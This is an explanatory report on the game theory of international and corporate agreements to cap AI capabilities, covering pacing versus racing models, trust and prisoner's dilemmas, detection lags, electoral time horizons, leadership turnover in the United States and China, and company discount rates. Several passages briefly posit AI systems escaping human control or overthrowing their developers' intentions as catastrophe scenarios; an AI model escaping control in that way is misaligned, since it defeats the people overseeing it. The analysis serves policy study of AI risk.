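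An agreement is most useful in the middle region, where both firms would be better off pacing but neither can bring it about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm slightly ahead considers slowing until its rival catches up, although the rival will keep racing regardless. Slowing would be worth 0.3396 times the leading firm's initial profit flow, slightly less than the 0.3448 times it would get from racing at once. In the lowest region, N is above C, so the firms have nothing to protect by pacing.

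Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs, because a cap that rises with safety then slows growth less. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers one cutoff from 0.5 to 0.2 and the other from 1 to 0.4. Firms that care about harm beyond their own lost profits would also pace at a lower hazard than the model requires.

Fudenberg and Koh next let firms respond to past behaviour, so they can use the grim trigger. As long as the hazard never exceeds (1−g)α, firms that start level on the safety line can sustain permanent pacing if and only if each firm values pacing at least as much as racing, now and at every capability they will later reach. This result holds for a wide range of profit functions and agrees with the basic formula, which reduces to C ≥ N when the detection lag is zero.

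### When patience stops mattering

Greater patience generally favours pacing in this model. The hazard usually grows as a race goes on, and a patient firm gives more weight to the dangerous later years. Suppose the hazard starts at zero on the safety line and rises by about 6.4 for each unit of capability above it, a slope that Fudenberg and Koh use in an example. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the effective hazard depends on r as follows:

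| Discount rate (r) | Effective hazard | What firms can sustain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 | Racing only |
| 5 | 0.62 | Racing or pacing |
| 3 | 0.90 | Racing or pacing |
| 2 | 1.12 | Pacing; always racing is not an equilibrium |

These discount rates look enormous because the unit of time is how long a firm needs to gain one unit of capability at full speed, rather than a year. If that takes four years, an r of 3 corresponds to a yearly rate of 0.75.

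The exception is a hazard that jumps to a fixed level as soon as capability crosses the line and stays there. This might describe a system that becomes able to escape human control at some point, if further capability adds no danger. The effective hazard is then λ, and the cutoffs (1−g)(α−β) and (1−g)α do not contain r, so a firm with an r of 10 would reach the same decision as one with an r of 2.

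The discount rate cancels because it reduces the value of pacing and racing in the same way. At every moment, racing adds a fixed amount of profit growth and a fixed hazard. Over any horizon, racing is better if the added growth exceeds the added hazard and worse if it falls short. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) has a similar cancellation in an earlier model, where a firm that stops can never restart. When firms in that model immediately see each other stop, the upper and lower limits on how far they advance depend on profits and the hazard but not on the discount rate.

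This result applies to firms that start level on the safety line. If capability has already passed the line, they must pause until safety catches up. During the pause their profits do not grow, and their existing systems remain dangerous. With a constant hazard of 0.75 and the other values above, both firms prefer pausing to racing only if the pause lasts no more than about 0.05 time units at an r of 5, 0.08 at an r of 3 and 0.14 at an r of 2. If a unit is four years, those limits are roughly two, four and seven months. Impatience therefore makes a late cap harder to sustain even when the hazard is constant.

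### How a detection lag brings patience back

Patience also matters when firms cannot see each other's progress immediately. Developers use new models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, L, before a firm's capability becomes visible and begins to affect profits and risk. A firm that secretly races builds a lead of (1−g)L before its rival responds, and keeps it because both firms then advance at the same speed.

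The longest lag that pacing can survive is the one at which breaching and complying are worth the same. Take α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a constant hazard of 0.75, which lies between the two cutoffs. In each situation, subtracting the growth of a firm's profit from r and adding any hazard gives the net rate at which it discounts:

- If both firms keep pacing, profit grows at 0.5 × (2−1) = 0.5 with no hazard, so the net rate is r − 0.5.
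- While one firm races and the other still paces, the racing firm's profit grows at 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, so its net rate is r − 1.5 + 0.75 = r − 0.75.
- Once both race, profit grows at 2 − 1 = 1, so the net rate is r − 1 + 0.75 = r − 0.25.

Complying is worth 1/(r−0.5). If E stands for e^(−(r−0.75)L), a breach is worth

(1−E)/(r−0.75) + E/(r−0.25)

The first term is the value of racing until the rival responds, and the second is the value of the race that follows. Setting the sum equal to 1/(r−0.5) and solving for E gives E = (r−0.25)/(2(r−0.5)). Taking logarithms then gives the longest tolerable lag:

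L = ln(2(r−0.5)/(r−0.25)) / (r−0.75)

When r is 3, the limit is ln(5/2.75)/2.25, or 0.598/2.25, which is about 0.27 time units. The limit is 0.15 when r is 5 and 0.43 when r is 2. If a time unit is four years, the limit is about 7 months at a yearly discount rate of 1.25, 13 months at 0.75 and 21 months at 0.5.

Repeating the calculation for other hazards shows how patience and danger combine:

| Constant hazard above the line | r = 5 | r = 3 | r = 2 |
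|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| 1 or more | Any lag | Any lag | Any lag |

Reducing r from 5 to 2 roughly triples the tolerable lag. Increasing the hazard from 0.6 to 0.9 multiplies the lag by about seven, so in this example a signatory's view of the danger matters more than its patience. Patience has no influence at the extremes, because a hazard of 0.5 leaves nothing to gain from pacing, and at 1 or above a firm gains nothing from breaching, even if nobody would ever find out.

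The direction of each effect is a safer guide than the number of months, which depends on assumptions that real signatories would not meet. The model assumes that there are only two firms, that both know the hazard and agree on it, and that safety advances at a steady speed however little anyone spends on it. Fudenberg and Koh think the results may also apply to the United States and China, but governments care about more than profits.

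### Trust dilemma or prisoner's dilemma

If the danger is great enough, a state may not want to break an agreement even while its rival complies. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that this is true of a race to superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks. They begin with two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to protect their survival.

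Katzke and Futerman reply that even if both assumptions hold, the leading state faces three dangers. Its rivals would see the project as a threat to their nuclear deterrents and might attack its data centres before it finished. A system able to defeat a great power's army would also threaten its own developers if they lost control of it, and they would have little time to prevent that because a decisive lead requires very rapid progress. The few people in control of the system would also be able to overthrow their own government.

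They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers restraint if the other holds back and racing if the other races. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for each state under mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for each when both race and 0 for restraint alone. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make restraint the best choice in every case and contradict their text.) With C = 10, T = 2 and N = 1, the basic threshold is (2−10)/(2−1) = −8, so every signatory meets it, including one that places no value on the future.

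In a trust dilemma, a signatory needs confidence that the other side will comply. If it puts the probability of that at q, restraint is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1−q), so restraint is better when q is above 1/9, or about 11%. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, q would have to be above 50%. The more both sides gain from restraint, the less sure each has to be that the other is complying, which is why Katzke and Futerman think imperfect verification would be enough.

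They also show how the argument can fail. In their example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds. Restraint would become the better choice only if an agreement reduced the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to below 10%.

Root (2026), in the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, reaches a more pessimistic result for most of the cases he models. He begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth but the equilibrium is for each country to sabotage the other. He then adds destabilising "wonder weapons" (made possible by AI breakthroughs), repeated play and the option of a preemptive strike,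 and each addition makes competition worse.

Repetition could do harm, even though the folk theorems rely on it. The threat of punishment works only if the victim of a breach can still carry it out, and a wonder weapon or a successful first strike could remove that ability. A state that expects to lose its means of retaliation has a reason to strike early, and a long future increases what it stands to lose by waiting.

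Root's last version adds the cumulative risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation, which could create the conditions for cooperation. Root agrees with Katzke and Futerman that a large enough shared danger can change the game, but they differ on whether to treat that danger as part of the race from the start.

### What decides between the two readings

Part of the answer depends on who bears the disaster and whether a second racer adds to it. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, imagines two players who each decide whether to start a process in which AI systems design their own better successors. A player that starts the process gains 1, and the process does expected damage d to both players. Conitzer works out particular values of d, and his payoffs give these full ranges:

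| Damage from one racer (d) | If two racers do twice the damage | If two racers do no more damage than one |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Both prefer a race | Both prefer a race |
| 0.5 to 1 | Prisoner's dilemma | Both prefer a race |
| Above 1 | Restraint is best whatever the other does | Trust dilemma |

Patience can rescue restraint only in the prisoner's dilemma. Conitzer expects the real situation to lie between that and the trust dilemma, which he compares to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if the other didn't, but once one does, the other may as well light them too. He thinks both would end up lighting candles mainly through habit, having lit smaller and safer ones for years.

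Tan (2025) goes further in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, arguing that a disaster shared by everyone deters nobody, however bad it is and however patient the players are. Suppose deploying a powerful system costs 10 and has a 60% chance of going safely. If it goes safely, the first to deploy gains V and the other gets nothing. If it doesn't, both lose D. Going first is worth 0.6V − 0.4D − 10, and letting the rival go first is worth −0.4D. Both values include the same expected loss from disaster, so going first is better whenever V exceeds about 17. But if D is 100, deployment has a positive expected value only when V exceeds about 83. Tan calls the range between 17 and 83 the "suicide region", and it widens as D grows.

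The algebra is right, but it compares deploying first with letting the rival deploy. A signatory that expects its rival to comply would compare deploying with nobody deploying, and D would then count in full. Tan acknowledges that his model covers a race already under way, in which each player assumes the other will accelerate. The model therefore describes signatories that no longer expect the cap to hold, which is a reason to agree on a cap before they reach that point.

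Tan also shows that concern about disaster can speed up a race. If a developer thinks its own system has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's only 50%, going first appears to reduce everyone's risk. With a D of 100, that apparent reduction is worth 10 to the developer, which covers the whole cost of deployment, so it would deploy even if V were zero.

The likelihood and severity of the disaster also determine which game the signatories are in. An earlier RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), derives a simple condition that separates two possible games. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI able to replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. The country that develops AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. A country that develops slowly while its rival accelerates has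 a chance x, below one half, of still being first. If either accelerates, both bear an expected cost c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5−x)(A−B) is greater than c, and a coordination game when it is less. In this model, a coordination game has the same structure as a trust dilemma.

With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, the gain from accelerating alone is 0.2 × 80 = 16. If a disaster would mean a loss of 200 for each country, each is tempted to breach when the chance that acceleration causes one is below 8%, and would rather comply, as long as the other does, when it is above 8%.

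Below this threshold, restraint again depends on future rounds. In Abraham and colleagues' repeated version, AGI may arrive in any round and end the game, so the chance that it does not arrive acts as the discount factor. If countries earn nothing before AGI arrives, the grim trigger sustains restraint when this chance is at least 1 − c/16. Countries that see less danger therefore need a longer horizon. With a 5% chance of disaster, c is 10, and AGI must have at least a 37.5% chance of not arriving in each round. With a 2% chance of disaster, that minimum rises to 75%.

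All these calculations use the danger that leaders perceive, which may differ from the actual danger. Katzke and Futerman assume informed states, and Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the risks in the same way, but neither assumption is safe. Conitzer describes a working group at an AI safety event in October 2026 that tried to list the conditions for safely starting recursive self-improvement. Its members proposed very different conditions, which he thinks is because they had different disasters in mind. If specialists disagree about what might go wrong, two rival governments may too.

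Public statements don't settle what leaders believe. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, recounts that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Amodei said he would prefer that. Their answers show that both men rank C above N, which is true in both a prisoner's dilemma and a trust dilemma. Asking whether they would keep to the pause if they could break it unnoticed would be more informative, because that compares C with T.

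Each signatory must also judge whether its rival sees the danger. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms are unsure whether they face a rational rival or one that will never stop. When firms have little trust that their rival is rational, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, they may stop immediately or race to disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Faster detection can do harm when trust is intermediate, because each firm may then prefer to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. Stopping first becomes worthwhile again only if detection is faster still.

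Signatories with different beliefs can be in different games under the same agreement. In the example with A = 100 and B = 20, suppose one country puts the chance of disaster at 10% and the other at 2.5%. For the first, c is 20, which is above 16, so it will comply if it trusts the second. For the second, c is only 5, so it is tempted to breach and will comply only if it thinks there is at least a 69% chance in each round that AGI won't arrive. Whether the cap holds depends on whether the less worried country has a long enough time horizon and whether the more worried one believes it does.

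## Estimating a government's time horizon: elections and changes of leader

A government's patience depends on who leads it. The prospect of a new leader can weaken a cap in two ways that are easy to confuse. A leader who may soon lose office may care less about what happens afterwards, and so be more willing to breach the cap. The other signatory may also doubt that the next leader will comply, which lowers the benefit it expects from the cap and makes it more willing to breach too.

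### Turning a term of office into a yearly hazard

Take a leader who faces an election every four years and has a 50% chance of losing each one. If a new leader would abandon the cap 60% of the time, the chance that it ends at any given election is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. An event with a probability P over n years has a yearly hazard rate of

−ln(1−P)/n

This gives about 0.09 for the end of the cap and 0.17 for the leader's loss of office.

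The other signatory cares only about whether the cap survives. If it discounts by 0.05 for delay, its ρ is 0.05 + 0.09 = 0.14. The leader's own ρ depends on w, the weight he or she gives to the country's payoffs after leaving office relative to the same payoffs while in office. A leader with a w of 1 loses something only if the successor abandons the cap, so ρ is again 0.14. A leader with a w of 0 places no value on anything after a defeat, whatever the successor does, so ρ is 0.05 + 0.17 = 0.22. Adding the 0.09 as well would count the same election twice.

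The table shows the longest detection lag each could tolerate under a moderate and a strong temptation, using the earlier payoffs (C = 3 and N = 1).

| Who is discounting | ρ | Longest lag if T = 5 | Longest lag if T = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other signatory, or a leader with w = 1 | 0.14 | 5.0 years | 2.1 years |
| A leader with w = 0.5 | 0.18 | 3.9 years | 1.6 years |
| A leader with w = 0 | 0.22 | 3.1 years | 1.3 years |

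Even a purely self-interested leader facing a strong temptation would keep to a cap if the other parties responded to a breach within about 15 months. So ordinary electoral turnover doesn't make a cap impossible.

These averages don't show when the risk falls. Just after an election, the other signatory has little reason to expect a change of policy for several years. In the year that includes the next handover, it faces the whole 30% risk, so its ρ for that year is about 0.41. A cap may therefore be fragile in the months before a new leader takes over, even if it looks safe on average.

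The payoffs also depend on how a new leader leaves the agreement. If the leader withdraws openly, both sides go back to racing and receive N. If the leader breaches in secret, the other signatory receives S, the payoff from complying alone, until it finds out.

### Evidence that elections shorten horizons

Some of the clearest evidence comes from votes on trade. Conconi, Facchini and Zanardi (2014), in *Policymakers' Horizon and Trade Reforms*, studied 29 final votes on trade liberalisation in the US Congress between 1973 and 2005. House members serve two-year terms and senators serve six-year terms, with a third of the Senate facing election every two years, so on any bill some senators were close to an election and others were years away. Senators do not choose which group they are in when a bill arrives, so comparing the groups is close to an experiment.

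Senators in the last two years of their terms were about 8 percentage points less likely to support a trade bill than those in their first two years, after controls for party, age and the trade interests of their states. The average predicted chance of a yes vote was 84%, so this is a relative fall of about a tenth. The paper gives this as 10 percentage points, but that figure is 8.1 points divided by 0.84. When Conconi and colleagues compared the same senators at different points in their terms, the fall was about 9 points. Hillary Clinton, for example, supported four trade bills in the first four years of her first term and opposed two in the last two years.

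Senators far from an election were also 10 or 11 points more likely than House members to vote yes, while senators within two years of an election did not differ significantly from House members. The effect disappeared among senators who were retiring or held safe seats, which suggests that the wish for re-election causes it. The check on safe seats is weak, though, because they account for only about 5% of the observations.

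An effect of this size could decide a close vote, but most senators supported trade bills even shortly before an election. The votes were also about whether to enter agreements or let the president negotiate them, so they don't show how elections affect the temptation to break an existing agreement.

*The Politics of Global Public Goods* (Harstad 2024) reviews similar findings on other policies. Tropical deforestation rises in election years, but forest fires in Indonesia fall in election years and rise the year after, presumably because voters notice fires. Governments are less likely to conclude an international agreement when a national election is near. The exception is environmental treaties in developing countries, which often ratify them before elections, partly because they receive support and concessions in return.

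The difference between fires and deforestation suggests that politicians favour whatever voters can see before they vote. Bonfiglioli and Gancia find something similar in a model where voters cannot observe policy choices and are unsure how able their leaders are. Incumbents in the model invest too little in costly policies whose benefits come later, because they want to look able before the election. An AI cap is an extreme case of such a policy. Voters cannot see its main benefit, which is avoiding a disaster, but they may well notice slower growth or a foreign rival's better model.

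Turnover can also produce present bias in leaders who have none as individuals. Harstad assumes that a party values each dollar of spending by an extra amount Δ when it is in office, because it can direct the money to its own projects. It expects to hold power in any future period with probability p. Giving up a dollar now costs it 1+Δ, while giving up a dollar later costs only 1+pΔ on average. The party therefore acts as if it multiplied all future payoffs by

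β = (1+pΔ)/(1+Δ)

If p is 0.5 and Δ is 1, β is 0.75, which raises the critical discount factor in the standard example from 0.5 to 0.57. The bias grows as parties become more polarised, because each then gains more from spending the money itself. A ruler who is certain to stay in power does not have this bias.

Psychology may add to this bias. *International Relations and the Psychology of Time Horizons* (Krebs and Rapport, 2012) draws on construal-level theory, which holds that people judge distant events mainly by how desirable they are and near ones more by how practical they are. A leader in any kind of government may therefore agree to a cap that starts in three years because it would make the world safer, then balk at the expense and difficulty of carrying it out once it starts.

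### When voters punish a breach

A leader's chance of re-election may depend on whether the leader keeps the agreement. Conconi and Sahuguet (2009), in *Policymakers' horizon and the sustainability of international cooperation*, model two permanent countries that play a repeated prisoner's dilemma through policymakers with limited but renewable terms. They show that if voters remove leaders who break agreements, cooperation can be easier to sustain between elected leaders than between rulers who live and govern for ever. A permanent ruler who breaches loses only the later benefits of cooperation, while an elected leader may also lose office.

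Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi (2015), in *Electoral Incentives, Term Limits and the Sustainability of Peace*, apply the idea to war and derive a formula. Let Z be the yearly value that a leader places on holding office. If voters always re-elect leaders who cooperate and always dismiss those who don't, the critical discount factor is

(T−C)/(T−N+Z)

With T = 5, C = 3 and N = 1, the threshold falls from 0.5 when Z is 0 to 0.33 when Z is 2 and 0.25 when Z is 4. For a permanent ruler, the threshold stays at 0.5 however much he enjoys power, because he keeps office whatever he does.

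The result relies on an assumption that leaders care as much about their country's payoffs after leaving office as before. In the terms used above, w is 1, so the prospect of defeat cannot shorten a leader's horizon. A leader with a w of 0 is a harder test. Suppose this leader has a δ of 0.9, an 80% chance each year of staying in office while complying, and a Z of 4, and that T is 9. The chance of losing office reduces the effective δ to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, slightly below the threshold of 0.75. Keeping the cap is worth (3+4)/(1−0.72) = 25. The value of breaching depends on what a breach does to the leader's chance of staying in office:

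| Yearly chance of staying in office after a breach | Value of breaching | Leader's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 34.3 | Breach |
| 80% | 25.9 | Breach |
| 70% | 21.5 | Comply |

The leader would comply if a breach reduced the yearly chance of staying in office from 80% to below about 78%, so even mild disapproval from voters could be enough to preserve the cap. But elections would make a breach more tempting if voters approved of it, for example because the government presented it as a way to overtake a dangerous rival. Someone estimating a democracy's time horizon therefore needs to know what its voters would think of a breach as well as when they next vote.

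Data on military disputes fit the idea that re-election restrains leaders. Conconi and colleagues estimated the yearly probability of a dispute between two countries, using a dataset that covers 1816 to 2001:

| Pair of countries | Yearly probability of a dispute |
|---|---|
| Two democracies without term limits | 0.16% |
| Two democracies, at least one with a leader in the first of two terms | 0.24% |
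| Two democracies, at least one with a leader who cannot run again | 0.53% |
| Two autocracies | 0.57% |
| A democracy and an autocracy | 0.63% |

Democracies whose leaders cannot run again are about as prone to conflict as autocracies. Countries with term limits may differ from others in ways that also affect conflict, but such differences less easily explain the gap between leaders' first and final terms. However, the prospect of re-election is especially suited to restraining leaders from war, because voters soon learn of a war and suffer its effects, whereas they might never hear of a secret training run.

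Pairs of one democracy and one autocracy, such as the United States and China, are no more peaceful than pairs of autocracies. In the model, this is because peace requires both leaders to prefer it, so electoral discipline on one side cannot make up for its absence on the other.

Elections can also undermine cooperation if voters judge leaders mostly on recent events (recency bias). A leader who breaches shortly before an election can show voters the gains before the retaliation comes. Harstad describes this as a re-election boost that the leader weighs against a longer-run re-election penalty. Fast detection would help, because a leader who breached six months before an election would face the response before the vote.

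Conconi and Sahuguet find that recency bias may lead policymakers to collude to get re-elected. For instance, two leaders with elections in different years could each tolerate the other's breach just before a vote. Term limits may then help, because a leader who cannot run again gains nothing from such a bargain, but otherwise they tend to harm cooperation. In an earlier version of the model (Sahuguet and Conconi, 2005, *Re-election Incentives and the Sustainability of International Cooperation*), full cooperation was sustainable only if policymakers could be re-elected.

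### Signing a treaty to bind a successor

Expecting to lose office may make a leader want an agreement more. *Present Bias in Politics and Self-Committing Treaties* (Harstad and Kessler, 2024) analyses environmental policy, where each government wants future governments to cut pollution but prefers to delay its own cuts. The next government can easily drop a domestic promise, but a treaty is harder to drop if doing so would end the other members' cooperation. If the treaty's obligations begin later, the incumbent also avoids having to make the cuts itself.

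Harstad and Kessler compare the harm that a country's pollution does at home (γ) with the harm it does to each other country (ε). Without present bias, at most three countries will join an ambitious binding agreement, because each would rather benefit from the others' efforts for free. With bias β, the maximum is

2 + √(1 + (1−β²)/(ε/γ)²)

If nobody can enforce the agreement, members must also prefer complying to breaching. In the model, after a breach, the others abandon the agreement with probability q. The table applies both conditions to values from one of Harstad and Kessler's examples, in which δ is 0.9, q is 0.5 and ε is a tenth of γ.

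| Present bias (β) | Most countries that would join | Most countries that would comply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 3 | None |
| 0.75 | 8 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 18 |
| 0.3 | 11 | 12 |
| 0.15 | 11 | 3 |

Moderate present bias helps compliance because a breach would also free later governments at home to pollute more than the incumbent wants. Strong present bias prevents compliance because the costs of complying are immediate, while punishment for a breach comes later. No agreement of this kind can be sustained if β is below 1/δ − 1, which is 0.11 here.

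How much of this applies to AI depends on who benefits from restraint. If a country's restraint helps every other country as much as it helps that country, so that ε equals γ, the maximum number of members at a β of 0.75 is three again. Restraint that reduces the risk of a worldwide AI disaster is close to that case, while restraint that reduces the risk of job losses or misuse at home is closer to the case in the table.

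The effect on compliance is more robust. For two countries with ε equal to γ and a δ of 0.9, compliance without present bias requires at least a 56% chance that one responds to the other's breach. This minimum falls to 42% at a β of 0.5, then rises to 76% at a β of 0.15. An unstable democracy could therefore be a better partner than its turnover suggests, provided its leaders dislike what their successors would do without an agreement.

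This motive disappears if a government can bind its successors by domestic means, because it then doesn't need a treaty. It is also much weaker if the treaty takes effect at once, because the incumbent then bears the burden too. Democracies are more likely than autocracies to join environmental treaties, which is consistent with the model but could have other explanations.

Harstad describes why a government might deliberately sign a weak treaty, one that it would honour but its opponents would not. Voters who want the treaty kept then have a reason to re-elect the government. If the penalties were strong enough to make both parties comply, voters would no longer have that reason.

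A government that dislikes restraint can use the same tactic in reverse by signing a treaty so weak that neither it nor the typical voter would want to comply, although its opponents would. A signature before an election is therefore poor evidence about the next government's conduct. The other signatory should ask whether the penalties are large enough to make the opposition comply.

### Whether new leaders keep old commitments

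The example at the start of this section gave a new leader a 60% chance of abandoning the cap. Judging by past alliances, that may be too high for a treaty with a democracy. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, examined what happened to bilateral military alliances between 1919 and 2001 when power passed to a leader with different domestic supporters. Such changes were associated with ending alliances before their scheduled dates in nondemocracies, but had no effect on the probability of early termination in democracies.

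*Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes, 2022) extended the work to economic sanctions and UN General Assembly votes, where democracies again tended to be more consistent. Leeds and Mattes argue that the way democracies select leaders and make policy gives a new leader less incentive and less opportunity to change course. The exception was trade, where a new leader with different supporters made policy change more likely in both democracies and nondemocracies.

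It isn't clear whether an AI cap would behave more like an alliance or like trade policy. A cap between rival states would be a security agreement, but it would also impose large costs on a few companies, which could lobby each new government to drop it. A cap also requires a sacrifice every year, while an alliance may demand little in peacetime. The trade result is therefore hard to dismiss, and a cautious estimate would assume a substantial chance that a new leader reverses the cap, even in a democracy.

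Turnover can also help repair an agreement. In *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation*, the political scientists Fiona McGillivray and Alastair Smith examine punishments aimed at individual leaders. Foreign states refuse to cooperate with a leader they have caught cheating, but only while that leader remains in office. Citizens then have a reason to remove the leader, if they can do so easily enough.

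For an AI cap, such a punishment would avoid one weakness of the grim trigger, because the other signatories would have a fixed point at which to restore cooperation. It would work best against democracies, where leaders are easier to remove. But it would be hard to apply if the other signatories punished by racing, since they could not easily undo the advances they had made while the offending leader was in office.

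Long-serving autocrats might be the most patient partners. The economist Mancur Olson argued that a ruler who expects to stay in power gains from the country's long-run prosperity, much as an owner does. *Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies* (Clague, Keefer, Knack and Olson, 1996) found that property and contract rights were stronger where an autocrat had held power for longer. This may be a sign of patience, but autocrats who govern well may also last longer.

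The results on alliances and military disputes show that a government that is patient in domestic policy may still be unreliable abroad. A leader's long tenure is also weak evidence of how much longer they will stay in office. An ageing ruler can expect less time in power each year, and if there is no agreed successor, other states cannot judge whether the next leader would keep a cap.

### The United States

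US policy on AI has already changed sharply with a change of president. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. Republicans promised in their 2024 election platform to repeal it, and President Trump did so on 20 January 2025, his first day in office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The order did not cap capabilities, and executive orders are unusually easy to reverse because a president can do it without anyone's consent. This case is therefore most relevant to a cap that rests on presidential authority alone.

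The legal form of a US commitment could greatly affect China's patience. As of December 2026, the next president will take office in a little over two years, and the Constitution bars Trump from being elected again, so a change of leader is almost certain. A president from the other party might revoke an executive order with a probability of 80%, and one from Trump's party with a probability of 20%. If each party is equally likely to win, the overall probability is 50%, or a yearly hazard of about 0.33. For a treaty or a law, the probabilities might be 40% and 10%, which gives 25% overall, or a yearly hazard of about 0.14.

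With 0.05 added for delay, China's ρ would be 0.38 for the executive order and 0.19 for the treaty or law. If T is 9, the longest tolerable detection lag would be about 9 months for the executive order and about 19 months for the treaty or law. The probabilities are guesses, so anyone using this method should try several sets of them.

Trump himself cannot run again, so the model of war described above gives him the same threshold as an autocrat. If he cared only about his time in office and the detection lag were 12 months, punishment for any breach after January 2028 would come too late to matter to him. Concern for his party's next candidate or for his legacy would lengthen his horizon, but nobody can measure either precisely.

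The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 did not change who is president, so they affect a cap mainly through Congress, which would have to make it durable. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. The senators elected in 2022, about a third of the Senate, enter the last two years of their terms in January 2027. If their support for an AI treaty fell by 8 points, as support for trade bills did among senators near an election, the treaty would lose about three votes. Belonging to the president's party raised support for trade bills by a similar 6 or 7 points, though party loyalty has probably become stronger since 2005.

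White House AI policy has also changed without a change of president. In January 2025, Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI, and that July his administration published an action plan called *Winning the Race*. The voluntary framework of June 2026 and the safety accord of that September then moved policy towards more oversight.

A foreign government would have to allow for US policy shifting back. If the White House reversed its position once every two years on average, the hazard would be 0.5 a year, more than the next presidential election adds in either example. One shift is too little evidence to estimate such a rate, but it suggests that counting only elections would make US policy look too stable.

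### China

Xi Jinping has led the Chinese Communist Party since November 2012, and in March 2018 China's legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency. He faces no competitive election, so voters can't shorten his time horizon or punish him for breaching an agreement. He is 73, an age at which a man's risk of death is roughly 3% a year, and the possibility of retirement or removal could add a few percentage points to his yearly chance of leaving office. A handover could come at the party congress due in 2027.

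If he has an 8% total chance of leaving office each year and a successor would have an even chance of dropping a cap, the change of leader adds only about 0.04 to the US government's ρ, while the next US presidential election adds 0.14 to 0.33 to China's. Whether a simple cap holds depends on the least patient signatory, so on these figures American politics is the larger problem.

But Xi's long tenure doesn't rule out sudden changes of policy. In December 2022, his government dropped most of its zero-Covid controls within weeks, after defending them for nearly three years. No legislature or court could have forced it to keep the controls, and the same would be true of a cap. The US government should therefore add a hazard for reversals under Xi himself, though it has less public debate to base its estimate on than China has when it studies Washington.

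China has publicly supported international governance of AI but has not proposed a cap on capabilities. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, it called for cooperation on safety and wider access to the technology, and in July 2025 it proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. Its 2017 national plan set the goal of becoming a leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Such plans suggest that Chinese leaders look many years ahead, but a long horizon favours restraint only if they expect the benefits of a cap to outlast a lead won by breaching it.

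## Estimating a company's time horizon: investors, financing and changes of chief executive

If investors require a return of 15% a year, $1.15 next year is worth the same to them as $1 now. Their yearly δ is 1/1.15, or 0.87, and ρ is ln 1.15, about 0.14. Discounting at this rate would rarely lead a company to break a cap by itself. Even investors who required 30% would have a δ of 0.77, well above the 0.5 needed in the standard example.

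Companies can still be much less patient than this. A company that runs out of money cannot collect the later benefits of a cap, so the risk of running out adds to the owners' discount rate. The managers who would decide whether to breach the agreement may also expect to leave soon, or their pay may depend on this year's results.

### The rates that companies use

Analysts can estimate a company's cost of capital, the return its investors require, from market prices, but managers often require a higher return from new projects. Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Corporate Discount Rates*, collected both figures from managers' conference calls with investors. In early 2014, for example, managers at the software company Intuit put its cost of capital at 9 to 9.5% but looked for returns of at least 15%. With T = 5, C = 3 and N = 1, a company could tolerate a detection lag of 7.8 years at the lower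 rate and 5.0 years at the higher one. An estimate based on the cost of capital can therefore overstate a company's patience.

Standard theory says that a company's discount rate should move with its cost of capital, but Gormsen and Huber found that managers take many years to adjust it. According to *Increased cost of capital and executive incentives*, a summary by the pay consultancy Guerdon Associates, the discount rate rises by only 0.3 percentage points on average when the cost of capital rises by 1 point. Forty percent of companies left their discount rate unchanged for ten years. A fall in AI shares would therefore probably change developers' base discount rates slowly, but their risk of running out of money could rise within weeks.

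Venture investors often require returns of 30% a year or more from young companies, partly because they expect many of those companies to fail. Anyone who starts from such a rate and then adds a hazard rate for failure counts the same risk twice.

### Evidence of short-termism

Many executives say they would sacrifice value for near-term results. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed 20 more. To meet an earnings target, 80% would cut spending on research, advertising or maintenance, and 55% would delay a new project even at a small cost in value. To smooth earnings, 78% would give up some value, though most of them only a little. More than three-quarters agreed that concern for their own reputation helps explain why managers try to hit earnings targets. The questions were hypothetical,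 but executives had little reason to exaggerate behaviour that makes them look bad.

Pay can have a similar effect. In *Equity Vesting and Investment*, Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2017) studied periods when chief executives became free to sell shares their companies had granted them years earlier. The timing of those sales had little to do with current opportunities, yet investment grew more slowly when more shares were about to become saleable.

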